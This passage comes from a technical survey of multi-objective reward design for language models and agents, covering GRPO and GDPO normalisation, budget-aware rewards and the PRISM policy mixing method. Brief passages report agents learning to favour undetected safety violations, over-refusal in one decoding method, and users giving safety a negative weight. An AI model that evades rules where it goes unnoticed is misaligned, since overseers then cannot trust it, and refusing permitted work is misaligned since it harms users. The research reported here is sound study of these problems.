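SFELLA penalises large losses steeply, but it gives little weight to unlikely ones because Smith and colleagues apply its curve to Q-values, which are averages over possible outcomes. A plan with a 1% chance of a safety score of −10 and otherwise a score of 0 has an average safety score of −0.1, which the curve turns into a penalty of about 0.11. Applying the curve to each outcome before averaging would give a penalty of about 220. The agent in the experiments would therefore take this risk for a very small gain on the task.

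A threshold applied to averages has the same weakness. At τ = −0.5, for example, the risky plan passes easily. Designers who worry about rare disasters would need to score individual runs instead.

### When doing nothing always wins

A strict rule can also stop an agent from acting at all. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) argue that this would be likely with dozens of goals, because almost any action is slightly bad for something. Suppose there are 40 goals and an action has a 5% chance of harming each one, independently of the others. Only about 13% of actions would harm none of them. If doing nothing scores zero on every goal, maximin would rank it above every action that harms at least one.

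SFELLA allows small harms when there is enough to gain. An action that gains 0.5 on one goal and loses 0.1 on each of three others scores 0.41 − 0.32 = 0.09, so it narrowly beats doing nothing. Smith and colleagues accept that strict priority is probably better when a minimum level of safety is required and the task is optional. In that case, an agent that stops when it can't find a safe way to continue is behaving as it should. Their case for the curves is stronger when the goals are several people's interests, or when failing at the task is itself harmful.

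### Safety as a penalty

Many designers instead use a weighted sum, subtracting a penalty for harm from the task reward. This can work if the penalty is large enough. In the example, the careful plan wins once a unit of safety counts for more than 1.4 units of the task. In the four test worlds, a plain sum with the safety reward multiplied by 100 had final scores of 36.0, 43.6, 43.0 and 40.0, which match those of the threshold rule. It also scored higher than the threshold rule during learning in every world. The experiments therefore do not show that a non-linear rule was necessary. Without that multiplier, the plain sum did badly because its weight on safety was far too low.

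A large enough task reward can outweigh any fixed penalty, as in the example from Brennan and colleagues. With a weight of 2 on safety, a plan worth 40 on the task and −10 on safety scores 20 and beats the careful plan's 5. SFELLA and the threshold at zero both rule out the first plan.

A penalty also depends on someone or something noticing the harm. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training can lead an agent to treat a safety rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what people want if breaking the rule still brings more expected reward, after penalties, than following it.

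Some training methods also cancel out much of an increase in the penalty. *TAP* (2026) examines GRPO, a method for training language models that compares several attempts at a task and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. A larger penalty increases the variation, so after rescaling it has little more influence than before. The penalty does not affect groups of attempts in which nothing goes wrong, and training on these groups still favours acting without checking first. When the penalty was multiplied by 4 or 8 in tests, most runs in risky situations still ended in a violation, and the agent rarely checked before acting. Where violations fell, the agent was not checking any more often.

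## Training language models on several rewards: scaling each one separately

The rescaling that cancelled much of the larger penalty in *TAP* is a standard step in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). Developers often use GRPO to train a language model on several rewards at once, such as rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a limited length. They usually add the rewards together, and the rescaling then affects how much each goal counts.

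### How GRPO compares answers

GRPO does without the critic network that PPO uses. Instead, it compares the model's answers to the same question with one another:

1. Sample a group of answers to one question, often 4 or 16.
2. Score each answer on every reward and add up the scores.
3. Subtract the group's average total from each answer's total.
4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the totals spread around their average.

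The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes every token in the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes a question with small differences in reward between answers influence training about as much as one with large differences. Suppose there are two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and the model gives two answers per question. On one question the totals are 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. On another question the totals are 0 and 2. Their average is 1 and their standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. Training reinforces the better answer to the second question no more strongly than the better answer to the first, even though it met both goals instead of one.

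### Normalising each reward before adding

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe this loss of information and propose a remedy. Their method, developed mostly at NVIDIA, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation for each reward separately. Only then does it add the results, using the designer's weights:

A = w₁(r₁ − mean₁)/σ₁ + w₂(r₂ − mean₂)/σ₂ + …

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the first reward within the group. A last step rescales the sums across all the questions in a training batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. The table leaves out that step and uses equal weights:

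| Rewards of the two answers | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| (3, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.71 and −0.71 | 0 and 0 |

In the second row, GDPO gives twice as strong a signal as in the first, as Liu and colleagues intended. The third row shows a drawback of GDPO. One answer scores 3 on correctness and 0 on format, and the other scores 0 on correctness and 1 on format. The totals are 3 and 1, so GRPO ranks the first answer higher. GDPO ranks the two equally, because dividing each reward by its own spread removes the scale the designer chose. It would still rank them equally if the first answer led by only 0.1 on correctness, even though the second answer would then have a much higher total.

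If a designer gives correctness a weight of 3 after the division, GDPO will favour the first answer. But the weight applies to rewards measured in standard deviations, and the size of a standard deviation changes from question to question. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect gives each reward a weight of w/σ on each question, where w is the designer's weight and σ is the reward's standard deviation among the answers to that question. A reward that varies little among the answers therefore counts for more, unless it does not vary at all. *DVAO* (2026) instead gives more weight to the rewards that vary most, on the view that a reward with little variation is mostly noise.

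Olaleye and colleagues point out that the effect is small for rewards of 0 or 1 in groups of four, where the standard deviation is always 0.50 or 0.58 if the reward varies. In larger groups it can matter. Suppose the model gives 16 answers, of which eight are correct and only one, a correct one, is too long. The standard deviation is 0.52 for correctness and 0.25 for length. The long correct answer and the short wrong answers each earn one point, so GRPO gives them all an advantage of −0.85. GDPO gives the long correct answer −2.78 and each wrong answer −0.72, so it penalises the correct answer almost four times as heavily as a wrong one.

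Liu and colleagues also argue that GDPO produces more distinct advantage values than GRPO, and *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that adding rewards before scaling them hides which rewards made up a total. That is true of any scalar reward, and it is a fault only if the designer did not intend equal totals to be equally good. One of Liu and colleagues' examples also fails. Three answers have rewards of (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no learning signal. They state that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here. It does for each reward separately, but with equal weights the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel.

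### Tool calls and mathematics

The first experiment trained models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues used two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters (1.5B and 3B), and averaged the results over five runs:

| Model and measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
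| 1.5B, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| 3B, accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| 3B, correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |

GDPO improved both measures for both models, though most of the improvement over the untrained models came from training at all.

A simpler remedy is to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, while totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and 1. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the 1.5B model, it reached 29.3% accuracy but never used the correct format. One likely reason is that the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. The division gives a full-sized signal even to a question whose responses differ only in format. Without it, that signal is small compared with those from questions whose responses differ in correctness.

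The mathematics experiment rewarded a correct answer with 1 and a response of at most 4,000 tokens with another 1. These goals compete, because models often solve hard problems by reasoning at length. The hardest test was AIME, an American mathematics competition. The figures are accuracy, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
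| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO beat GRPO on both goals for every model. Both methods made answers much shorter, but they left all three models somewhat less accurate than before training, when the 1.5B model's accuracy was 29.8%.

On four other sets of mathematics problems, the 1.5B model was more accurate after training with GDPO than after training with GRPO or before any training. For the larger models, accuracy on those sets differed by at most one percentage point between the two methods, and each was sometimes ahead. GDPO kept more responses within the length limit in every case. This fits the example with 16 answers, where GDPO penalises a rare long response very heavily.

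Training was also more stable with GDPO than with GRPO. With both methods, the 1.5B model learned to keep nearly all its responses short within about 100 training steps, and its correctness dropped at first. Correctness recovered better under GDPO and was still improving when training ended at step 500. Under GRPO, it began to fall again after about step 400.

### Why a smaller weight on length changed little

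A designer who cares more about correctness might simply give length a smaller weight. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 7B model. These are the shares of AIME responses over the limit:

| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% |

Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 barely changed the model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty, since learning to stop early is far easier than learning to solve hard problems. A weight also matters only when the goals conflict. If two answers are both wrong or both correct, the shorter one has the higher total at any positive weight, so these comparisons all teach the model to be brief.

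GRPO can also cancel the weight completely. If every answer to a question is wrong, only the length reward varies, so dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages for a weight of 0.25 as for a weight of 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses this problem in agents that receive a small extra reward for good predictions. When every attempt at a task fails, the division scales up the small differences in the extra reward to a standard deviation of 1. GDPO applies its weights after dividing each reward by its standard deviation, so a small weight still has a small effect in such groups, which is closer to what the designer intended.

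### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Liu and colleagues had more success when they changed the reward itself, so that a short response earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With equal weights, the totals are:

| Response | Separate length reward | Conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
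| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

Only the third row changes. A short wrong answer used to get the same reward as a long correct one and now gets none, so the model gains nothing by giving up early on a hard problem. This non-linear rule is applied to each response. It resembles the thresholded rules for safety because length counts only once the answer is correct, so a long correct answer scores higher than a short wrong one whatever the weight on length.

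With GDPO, the conditional reward raised the 7B model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it scored before this training. The share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share over the limit from 2.1% to 29.2%. On this test, changing the reward improved accuracy about as much as changing the normalisation, and accuracy was highest with both changes.

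Liu and colleagues add that the weights had more predictable effects once the reward was conditional. This is clearly true for GRPO. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 in three steps raised the share of long AIME responses from 29.2% to 38.3%, then 43.8%, then 51.2%. For GDPO, the first step raised the share from 12.3% to 31.9%, but the next two raised it only to 32.8%.

*One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) uses a similar condition for agents that answer questions by searching. Only correct answers earn a reward for saving, which is proportional to the share of the search budget left over. An agent that answers correctly after using 30% of its budget earns 0.7. The method also gives saving more weight on questions that the model usually answers correctly, because correctness hardly distinguishes its answers to those questions.

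Conditional rewards have the drawback of being correlated with each other. Olaleye and colleagues trained a tool-calling model whose rewards for format, length and structure were all zero unless its accuracy score was positive. Adding such rewards counts their shared component several times, so the weights no longer reflect each goal's separate influence.

One method removes the correlations between rewards before adding them, but this can give a goal a negative weight. With weights of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.98 between two rewards, the corrected weights are 2.94 and −2.01, so the model earns more by failing on the second goal. This happened in a mathematics experiment, where the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In tool calling with three or four rewards, the method earned nearly 4% more reward than GDPO during training, but its accuracy on new problems was slightly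 lower.

### Does separate scaling hold up elsewhere?

Liu and colleagues conclude that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO. Later comparisons by other teams are less favourable. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, tested both while introducing their own method, PRISM, which trains a separate policy for each reward. These are the overall scores on science questions, which combine accuracy and format:

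| Model | GRPO on the plain sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.44 | 44.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.18 | 63.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.71 | 68.01 |

GDPO was clearly better on one model, barely better on another and slightly worse on the third. When the goals were helpfulness and safety, the two methods performed almost identically. Liang and colleagues had an interest in showing that PRISM beat both, but no obvious reason to favour either of the older methods.

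The tool-calling results do support GDPO. It raised the share of correctly formatted calls from 64.4% to 93.8%, and accuracy under the stricter of two marking schemes from 27.8% to 36.4%. This suggests that separate scaling helps most when one reward would otherwise outweigh another, as a correctness reward with a range of 6 can outweigh a format reward with a range of 1.

Liang and colleagues also trained tool-calling models on correctness alone, then added a reward for format, then one for length. As they added rewards, correctness fell clearly under GDPO but stayed fairly stable under plain summing, which did worse on the added goals. One would expect GDPO's drop, because it gives every reward equal influence and correctness goes from being the only goal to being one of three.

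In a comparison on programming tasks, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, combined seven rewards, including ones for code that runs, passes all its tests and runs fast. The figures are the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks:

| Size of Qwen2.5-Coder | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5B | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3B | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
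| 7B | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO helped only the largest model noticeably. Hu and colleagues' own method, CorrGRPO, did best at every size. It keeps the plain sum, so it ranks the answers to a question exactly as the designer's weights do. Its only change to GRPO is to replace the standard deviation, by which GRPO divides, with the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards (including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself).

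CorrGRPO still loses the information that GDPO was meant to preserve. If one answer fails both goals and the other meets one of them, only one reward varies, so the divisor is 1 and the advantages are −0.5 and 0.5. If the other answer meets both goals, the totals are twice as far apart. But the two rewards are then perfectly correlated, so the four correlations add up to 4, the divisor is 2, and the advantages are again −0.5 and 0.5. GRPO's failure to distinguish these cases is therefore probably not what held it back on the programming tasks.

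### Eleven rewards for agents with a budget

Length is one thing a model should limit. An agent that works over many turns may also have a budget for tokens, tool calls or steps, and the user may set a different budget each time. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and the University of Oxford, compares eleven ways of rewarding such agents.

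They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing code that operates simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a text-based grid world. At every turn, the prompt stated the total budget and the amount left. They trained all the agents with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so larger penalties still had a larger effect on training even when every attempt at a task failed.

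Four of the designs illustrate the choices. Each gives 1 for success within the budget:

- **Gate** gives nothing for any run that goes over budget.
- **Gate-Neg** gives −1 for any such run.
- **Sigmoid-Gate** subtracts a penalty that grows smoothly from 0 towards 1 as the overspending increases.
- **Dual** subtracts up to 0.5 for the amount of overspending, and up to another 0.5 that depends on how often the agent has been exceeding that particular budget.

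The table gives the reward for a run that goes 50% over budget, with Dual's second penalty at its maximum. The last column shows how many percentage points a design's rate of success within budget falls below the best design's at each budget, averaged over the budgets.

| Design | Success, 50% over | Failure within budget | Failure, 50% over | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
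| Gate-Neg | −1 | 0 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 0.54 | 0 | −0.46 | 3.82 |
| Dual | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 2.92 |

No design was best on every measure. Dual had the smallest average gap, and Sigmoid-Gate most often came first at individual budgets. Agents trained with Gate-Neg were generally the best at staying within budget without being cut off, but they completed fewer tasks.

For example, suppose an agent near its limit has a 40% chance of finishing in time if it continues, and will otherwise go over budget and fail. Stopping earns 0. Continuing is worth 0.4 on average under Gate, so the agent should try, but 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 under Gate-Neg, so it should give up. As with the strict safety rules, whether this caution is a fault depends on how much harm going over budget would do.

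Gate, which is just another conditional reward, did nearly as well as the more elaborate designs. It did much better than ending each training run when the budget ran out (an average gap of 7.56 points). Lamb and colleagues think agents benefit from seeing runs that exceed the budget, because training can then discourage the actions that caused the overrun. A design that penalised every action from the start had an average gap of 3.75 points, so penalising actions early gave no clear advantage.

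The better designs taught agents to plan. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 tool calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, and 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. An agent rewarded only for success made about one call per step whatever its budget, even though its prompt gave the same advice about combining calls. The trained agents also adapted to budgets they had not seen in training, and to a different set of personal-assistant tasks.

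The ranking of the leading designs is uncertain because most comparisons used a single training run and the gaps between Dual, Gate and Sigmoid-Gate are less than one percentage point. Each agent managed only one resource at a time, so the study doesn't show how an agent would trade tokens against tool calls. Because no agent always kept to its budget, a user with a strict limit would still need to enforce it outside the agent.

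### Focusing on one goal at a time

The methods described so far train on all the goals at every step. *MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead emphasises whichever goal is currently improving fastest. It trains models to play characters, with separate rewards for basic conversation, knowledge of the character and style of speech. These goals can conflict. If the character is a teenager, a long answer with bullet points may show plenty of knowledge but sound nothing like one.

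Suppose three answers have rewards of (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Their totals are equal, so GRPO treats them alike, although the last one is a bad example for a model that needs to improve on the first goal. MOA deals with this in three steps:

1. For each reward, fit a straight line to its recent averages and measure how far the current average is above that trend.
2. Give more weight to the rewards that are further above their trends. The one furthest above becomes the pivot.
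3. Keep the largest set of answers that the pivot reward and the weighted total rank in the same order, and ignore the rest.

For example, suppose four answers have pivot rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 and weighted totals of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The first has the highest total but the lowest pivot reward, so MOA drops it. The other three rank in the same order on both measures, so MOA learns from them.

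On PersonaGym, a role-playing test scored out of 5, an 8B model trained on example dialogues scored 4.58. Further training with GRPO lowered this to 4.34, while MOA raised it to 4.75. MOA also had the model think before answering and added one answer from GPT-4o, a stronger model, to each group. With these two changes but without the pivot method, the score was 4.70, so the pivot method accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.41-point gap between GRPO and MOA. It also gave small gains on two other models and on a second benchmark, so it probably helps a little.

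GPT-4o also scored the answers in both training and testing, which could favour a model trained on its scores. Liao and colleagues checked this by having Claude mark the PersonaGym answers of MOA and GPT-4o. Both scored 4.66, but they did not include GRPO in the check.

They argue that MOA should learn faster, but they assume that the gradients for different goals are at right angles, which excludes the conflicts MOA was designed to handle. Choosing the fastest-improving goal could also be risky when one goal is much easier than the rest. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, for instance, MOA would probably have selected length first, while correctness was falling.

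## Choosing the trade-off after training: separate policies for separate rewards

GRPO and GDPO merge all the rewards into one training signal, so a developer who wants a different balance between goals has to retrain the model. PRISM, which Liang and colleagues compared with both, trains a separate policy for each reward and combines them only as the model writes its answer. This lets a developer adjust the weight on each reward after training, as with the multi-policy methods for simpler agents.

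### How PRISM works

A developer with N rewards trains N + 1 policies. Each of the first N learns to score well on one reward. The last, called the negative policy, learns to produce answers that fail on any of the rewards, so that the model can avoid them. Storing N + 1 language models would take a lot of space, so the policies share one model and each has its own learned prefix, a set of numbers that the model processes along with the question as if it were extra text.

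The model writes an answer one token at a time:

1. Run the model with each prefix on the question and the answer so far. Each run gives every possible next token a score, called a logit.
2. Multiply each reward policy's scores by that policy's weight, α, and add up the results.
3. Subtract the negative policy's scores, multiplied by a weight γ.
4. Convert the totals into probabilities, draw a token and add it to the answer in every run.

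During training, this combined policy generates a group of answers to each question. PRISM calculates each answer's advantage on each reward separately, and each reward policy learns only from the advantages on its own reward. For the negative policy, PRISM converts the advantages into numbers between 0 and 1 and takes their geometric mean. A low mean marks a failure. For example, advantages of 1.5 and −1.5 become 0.82 and 0.18, which have a geometric mean of 0.39. An answer that is average on both rewards has a mean of 0.5, so PRISM treats the first answer as the worse failure. Training the negative policy changes only its own prefix, which keeps it from damaging the shared model.

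### Why multiplying policies works

The justification starts from a common way of training language models, which maximises a reward R minus a penalty for departing from a reference model μ:

E[R] − (1/η) KL(π‖μ)

KL measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the reference's, and a larger η allows a larger departure. The best policy for a reward R₁, written π₁, multiplies the reference probability of each answer o by exp(ηR₁(o)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. It is the best because, for R₁, the expression above equals a constant minus (1/η) KL(π‖π₁), which is highest when π = π₁.

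For the weighted sum α₁R₁ + α₂R₂, the best policy is by the same argument proportional to

μ exp(η(α₁R₁ + α₂R₂))

If the weights add up to 1, μ equals μ^α₁ × μ^α₂, and the expression splits into

[μ exp(ηR₁)]^α₁ × [μ exp(ηR₂)]^α₂

Apart from rescaling, each bracket is the best policy for one of the rewards, so for any weights, the best policy for the weighted sum is proportional to π₁^α₁ × π₂^α₂. Similarly, if the objective also subtracts γ times a penalty for failing on any reward, the product is divided by the negative policy raised to the power γ, and the weights must satisfy α₁ + α₂ − γ = 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into the weighted sum of scores in steps 2 and 3.

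### Choosing one token with different weights

Suppose someone asks how to remove a wasps' nest, and the answer could begin with "Spray", "Wear" (protective clothing) or "Call" (a pest controller). One policy learned to be helpful and another to be safe. The invented scores below use γ = 0.2, so the other two weights add up to 1.2:

| Token | Helpful | Safe | Negative | Total, weights 0.9 and 0.3 | Total, weights 0.6 and 0.6 | Total, weights 0.3 and 0.9 |
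|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Wear | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Call | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

Changing the weights on helpfulness and safety changes the most likely token without changing the model. With most of the weight on helpfulness, the most likely token is "Spray", with a probability of 69%. With equal weights it is "Wear", and with most of the weight on safety it is "Call".

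"Wear" resembles policy B in the robot example. Without the negative policy, the weights would add up to 1 and "Wear" would always total 1.5, while the better of the other two would total at least 2. "Wear" can rank first only because the negative policy penalises answers that neglect one goal. PRISM is therefore not restricted to a weighted sum of the rewards, although the experiment on adjusting its weights used a γ of only 0.05.

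### Science questions, tool use and safety

For science questions, Liang and colleagues rewarded correct answers and a required format. They tested the models on ScienceQA and the harder GPQA, and compared PRISM with GDPO and two versions of GRPO, one of which added the rewards and the other multiplied them. The overall score averages three percentages: answers in the right format, correct answers, and answers that are both. Below, the format and accuracy figures are averages over the two tests, with the strongest competing method first and PRISM second:

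| Model | Reported gain in overall score | Correct format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 17.8 points | 53.4%, 88.3% | 48.1%, 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.0 points | 88.2%, 93.7% | 52.8%, 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.6 points | 93.9%, 93.6% | 56.7%, 58.0% |

The gain of 8.0 points appears to be a mistake. It depends on a GPQA average of 58.45, but the mean of the three percentages being averaged is 47.62. With the corrected figure, the gain is about 2.6 points.

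The largest gain, 17.8 points, was for the DeepSeek model, which never used the required format before training. About 12 of those points came from better formatting, 5 from answers that were both correct and well formatted, and only 1 from accuracy. PRISM improved accuracy on all three models, but by much less than the overall scores suggest.

PRISM and GDPO performed similarly on tool use. PRISM got the format right in 95.2% of cases and GDPO in 93.8%. PRISM's accuracy was 53.5% under the more lenient marking scheme and 36.2% under the stricter one, compared with 52.1% and 36.4% for GDPO. Unlike GDPO, PRISM kept nearly all its accuracy when Liang and colleagues added rewards for format and length. It also neared its final performance after about 3,000 training steps, while the other methods needed more than 6,000.

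When the goals were helpfulness and safety, PRISM scored highest on both in all three tests, which suggests that it did not simply trade one for the other. But the differences were small. On one test, helpfulness rose from 3.03 to 3.17 and harmlessness from 3.49 to 3.65. These scores came from reward models, and a policy can learn to score well on a particular reward model without improving in the way people want.

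Liang and colleagues tested the adjustable weights only on tool use. They gave one goal a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each, and each goal did best when it had the largest weight. In one example, a user wanted two cinema tickets. When correctness had the largest weight, the model called the tool that buys tickets. With the emphasis on format, it wrote a tidy call to the wrong tool, which looks up showing times. With the emphasis on length, it reasoned for 164 words instead of 126 and also called the wrong tool. The weights clearly affect the model's behaviour, but three settings don't show how smoothly that behaviour changes. Nobody tested the more important use, which is adjusting the balance between helpfulness and safety.

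### Cost and assumptions

The largest model had 3 billion parameters, and no experiment used more than three rewards. With three rewards, every token requires four runs of the model. The runs happen in parallel, so the time per answer rose only from 2.01 to 2.12 seconds. But computation still grows with the number of rewards, and a company with busy servers would have to pay for the extra capacity.

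The derivation also assumes that each policy has reached its own optimum. Real training stops short of this, and in PRISM each reward policy's updates change the model that the others share. The combined policy generates the training answers, so the weights used in training affect what every policy learns. A user who later chooses very different weights relies on combinations the model was not trained with.

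The product formula applies to whole answers, but PRISM combines the policies one token at a time, which can give different results. Suppose two policies each give a 50% chance to starting an answer with A or B. After A, one policy gives 98% to one continuation and 2% to another, and the other policy reverses these probabilities. After B, the two policies agree completely. With equal weights and no negative policy, the formula for whole answers starts with B 78% of the time, because the policies conflict after A. Combining token by token starts with B only half the time, because each policy scores the next token as if it alone will choose the later ones, as in the basic Hybrid Reward Architecture.

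Training on answers from the combined policy probably reduces this problem, since each policy then learns from the text that the combination produces. When Liang and colleagues let each policy write its own training answers instead, tool-use accuracy dropped by 1.0 point under the lenient scheme and 1.6 points under the strict one.

### Averaging parameters and other alternatives

An older method combines the models themselves. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one copy of a model for each reward and averaged the copies' parameters:

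θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

This is surprising, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. But copies that start from the same pretrained model usually stay close enough that averaging their parameters produces a model that performs well. On two summarisation tasks, averaging two copies gave about the same range of trade-offs as training a separate model for each of many weightings. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single copy.

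Averaging the policies' parameters is not guaranteed to work. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards is not always among the averages. For example, reversing the signs of two matrices in a model's attention layer can leave its output unchanged, because the model multiplies the matrices together. Averaging the original with the reversed copy would set both matrices to zero.

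Their own method, multi-objective decoding, multiplies finished policies as PRISM does, but without a negative policy or joint training. With three equally weighted goals, it earned 12.8% more reward than averaging. It can also combine models of different sizes. Adding two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one for general quality, to a 7-billion-parameter coding model raised the coding score from 41.7% to 45.1% and lowered the score on a toxicity test from 5 to 0.6.

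In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from multi-objective decoding, which refused 66.6% of their prompts, compared with 29.9% for the original model. In their own system, some goals' scores vary much more than others'. Equal weights would have given honesty only about 9% of the influence, so they rescale each goal's scores before combining them. Even then, changing the weights had little measurable effect on how well each goal was met. PRISM doesn't rescale its policies' scores, so its weights may also be a poor guide to how much each goal influences the result.

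Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, object that combining finished policies never trains the intermediate trade-offs directly. Their method, MAESTRO, trains a single policy that takes the weights from its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and trains it most on the weights where it currently performs worst. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, against 18.53 for parameter averaging and 101.94 for training eleven separate models. They report that MAESTRO matched or beat the separate models on conversations. They did not compare it with PRISM, which partly avoids their objection by training on combined answers, though not across the whole range of weights.

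Outside language models, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, make a trained policy's decisions fairer without retraining it. They train a separate critic to estimate how much each action would improve a fairness score. At run time, the agent multiplies the policy's probability for each action by an exponential function of the critic's estimate, with an adjustable strength.

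The fairness score sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and totals so far of (10, 2), one more point for the second goal raises the score to 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1, while one more for the first raises it to 4.7. As with maximin, the best action depends on the totals so far, so the critic takes them as an input. Siddique and colleagues say the score should be applied to average returns, but their critic learns the average of each run's score. These two calculations can favour different policies, as in the coin toss between A and C.

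In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted agents kept the two populations more balanced than agents trained for fairness from the start. The method did badly in a task with four crops. An adjusted PPO agent harvested 804 points in total but only 0.03 from its least-harvested crop, whereas a PPO agent trained for fairness harvested 483 and 52. The likely reason is that the critic assumes the original policy will resume after each action. If that policy always returns to the same crop, one step towards another crop achieves little. (Training for fairness was not reliable either, since it also left one crop almost untouched with the other two learning algorithms.)

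### Who sets the weights

Adjustable weights matter most when people want different things. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that multi-objective methods suit this case because each value can have its own reward and each user can have a different trade-off without retraining. They describe an agent that watches how a person reacts to its actions. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its estimate of what the person wants and switches to another policy. Rame and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues also object to leaving the trade-off to engineers.

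This argument is convincing for matters such as humour or answer length, which mostly affect the user, but weaker when an answer affects other people. For such cases, Vamplew and colleagues suggest that everyone affected could choose a policy by consultation or vote, or that a fairness score like the one above could combine their preferences. They acknowledge that voting is slow and has well-known flaws. Most existing methods also handle only two to four goals, while one standard theory of human values lists ten.

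A user who can adjust the weights can also turn safety down. Shi and colleagues found that giving safety a negative weight made a model increasingly harmful, so someone can use a policy trained for safety to make a model less safe. Turning safety up as far as possible can make a model less helpful. Lee and colleagues asked their model which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed some. With equal weights, it added advice about laws and licences, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

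One safeguard is to let users move the weights only within limits. Rame and colleagues support "personalization within bounds", in which models trained on carefully inspected rewards mark the boundaries. But a minimum weight on safety doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety. In the wasp example, "Spray" wins even when safety has a weight of 0.3.

Karmakar and colleagues suggest a stricter approach, in which the system first discards any continuation whose estimated harmfulness is above a threshold. The user's weights would then affect only the choice among the remaining continuations, as under the thresholded rules for safety. This requires a reliable estimate of harm, which is difficult to get when the harm becomes clear only later in the answer.

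These safeguards also work only if someone other than the user controls the system. A company that runs PRISM on its own servers can keep users from accessing the weights. MAESTRO's weights are ordinary text in the prompt, so the company would also have to stop users from writing their own. Users who can download the model and run it themselves can set any weights and remove the threshold.

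## How people decide which goal to put first

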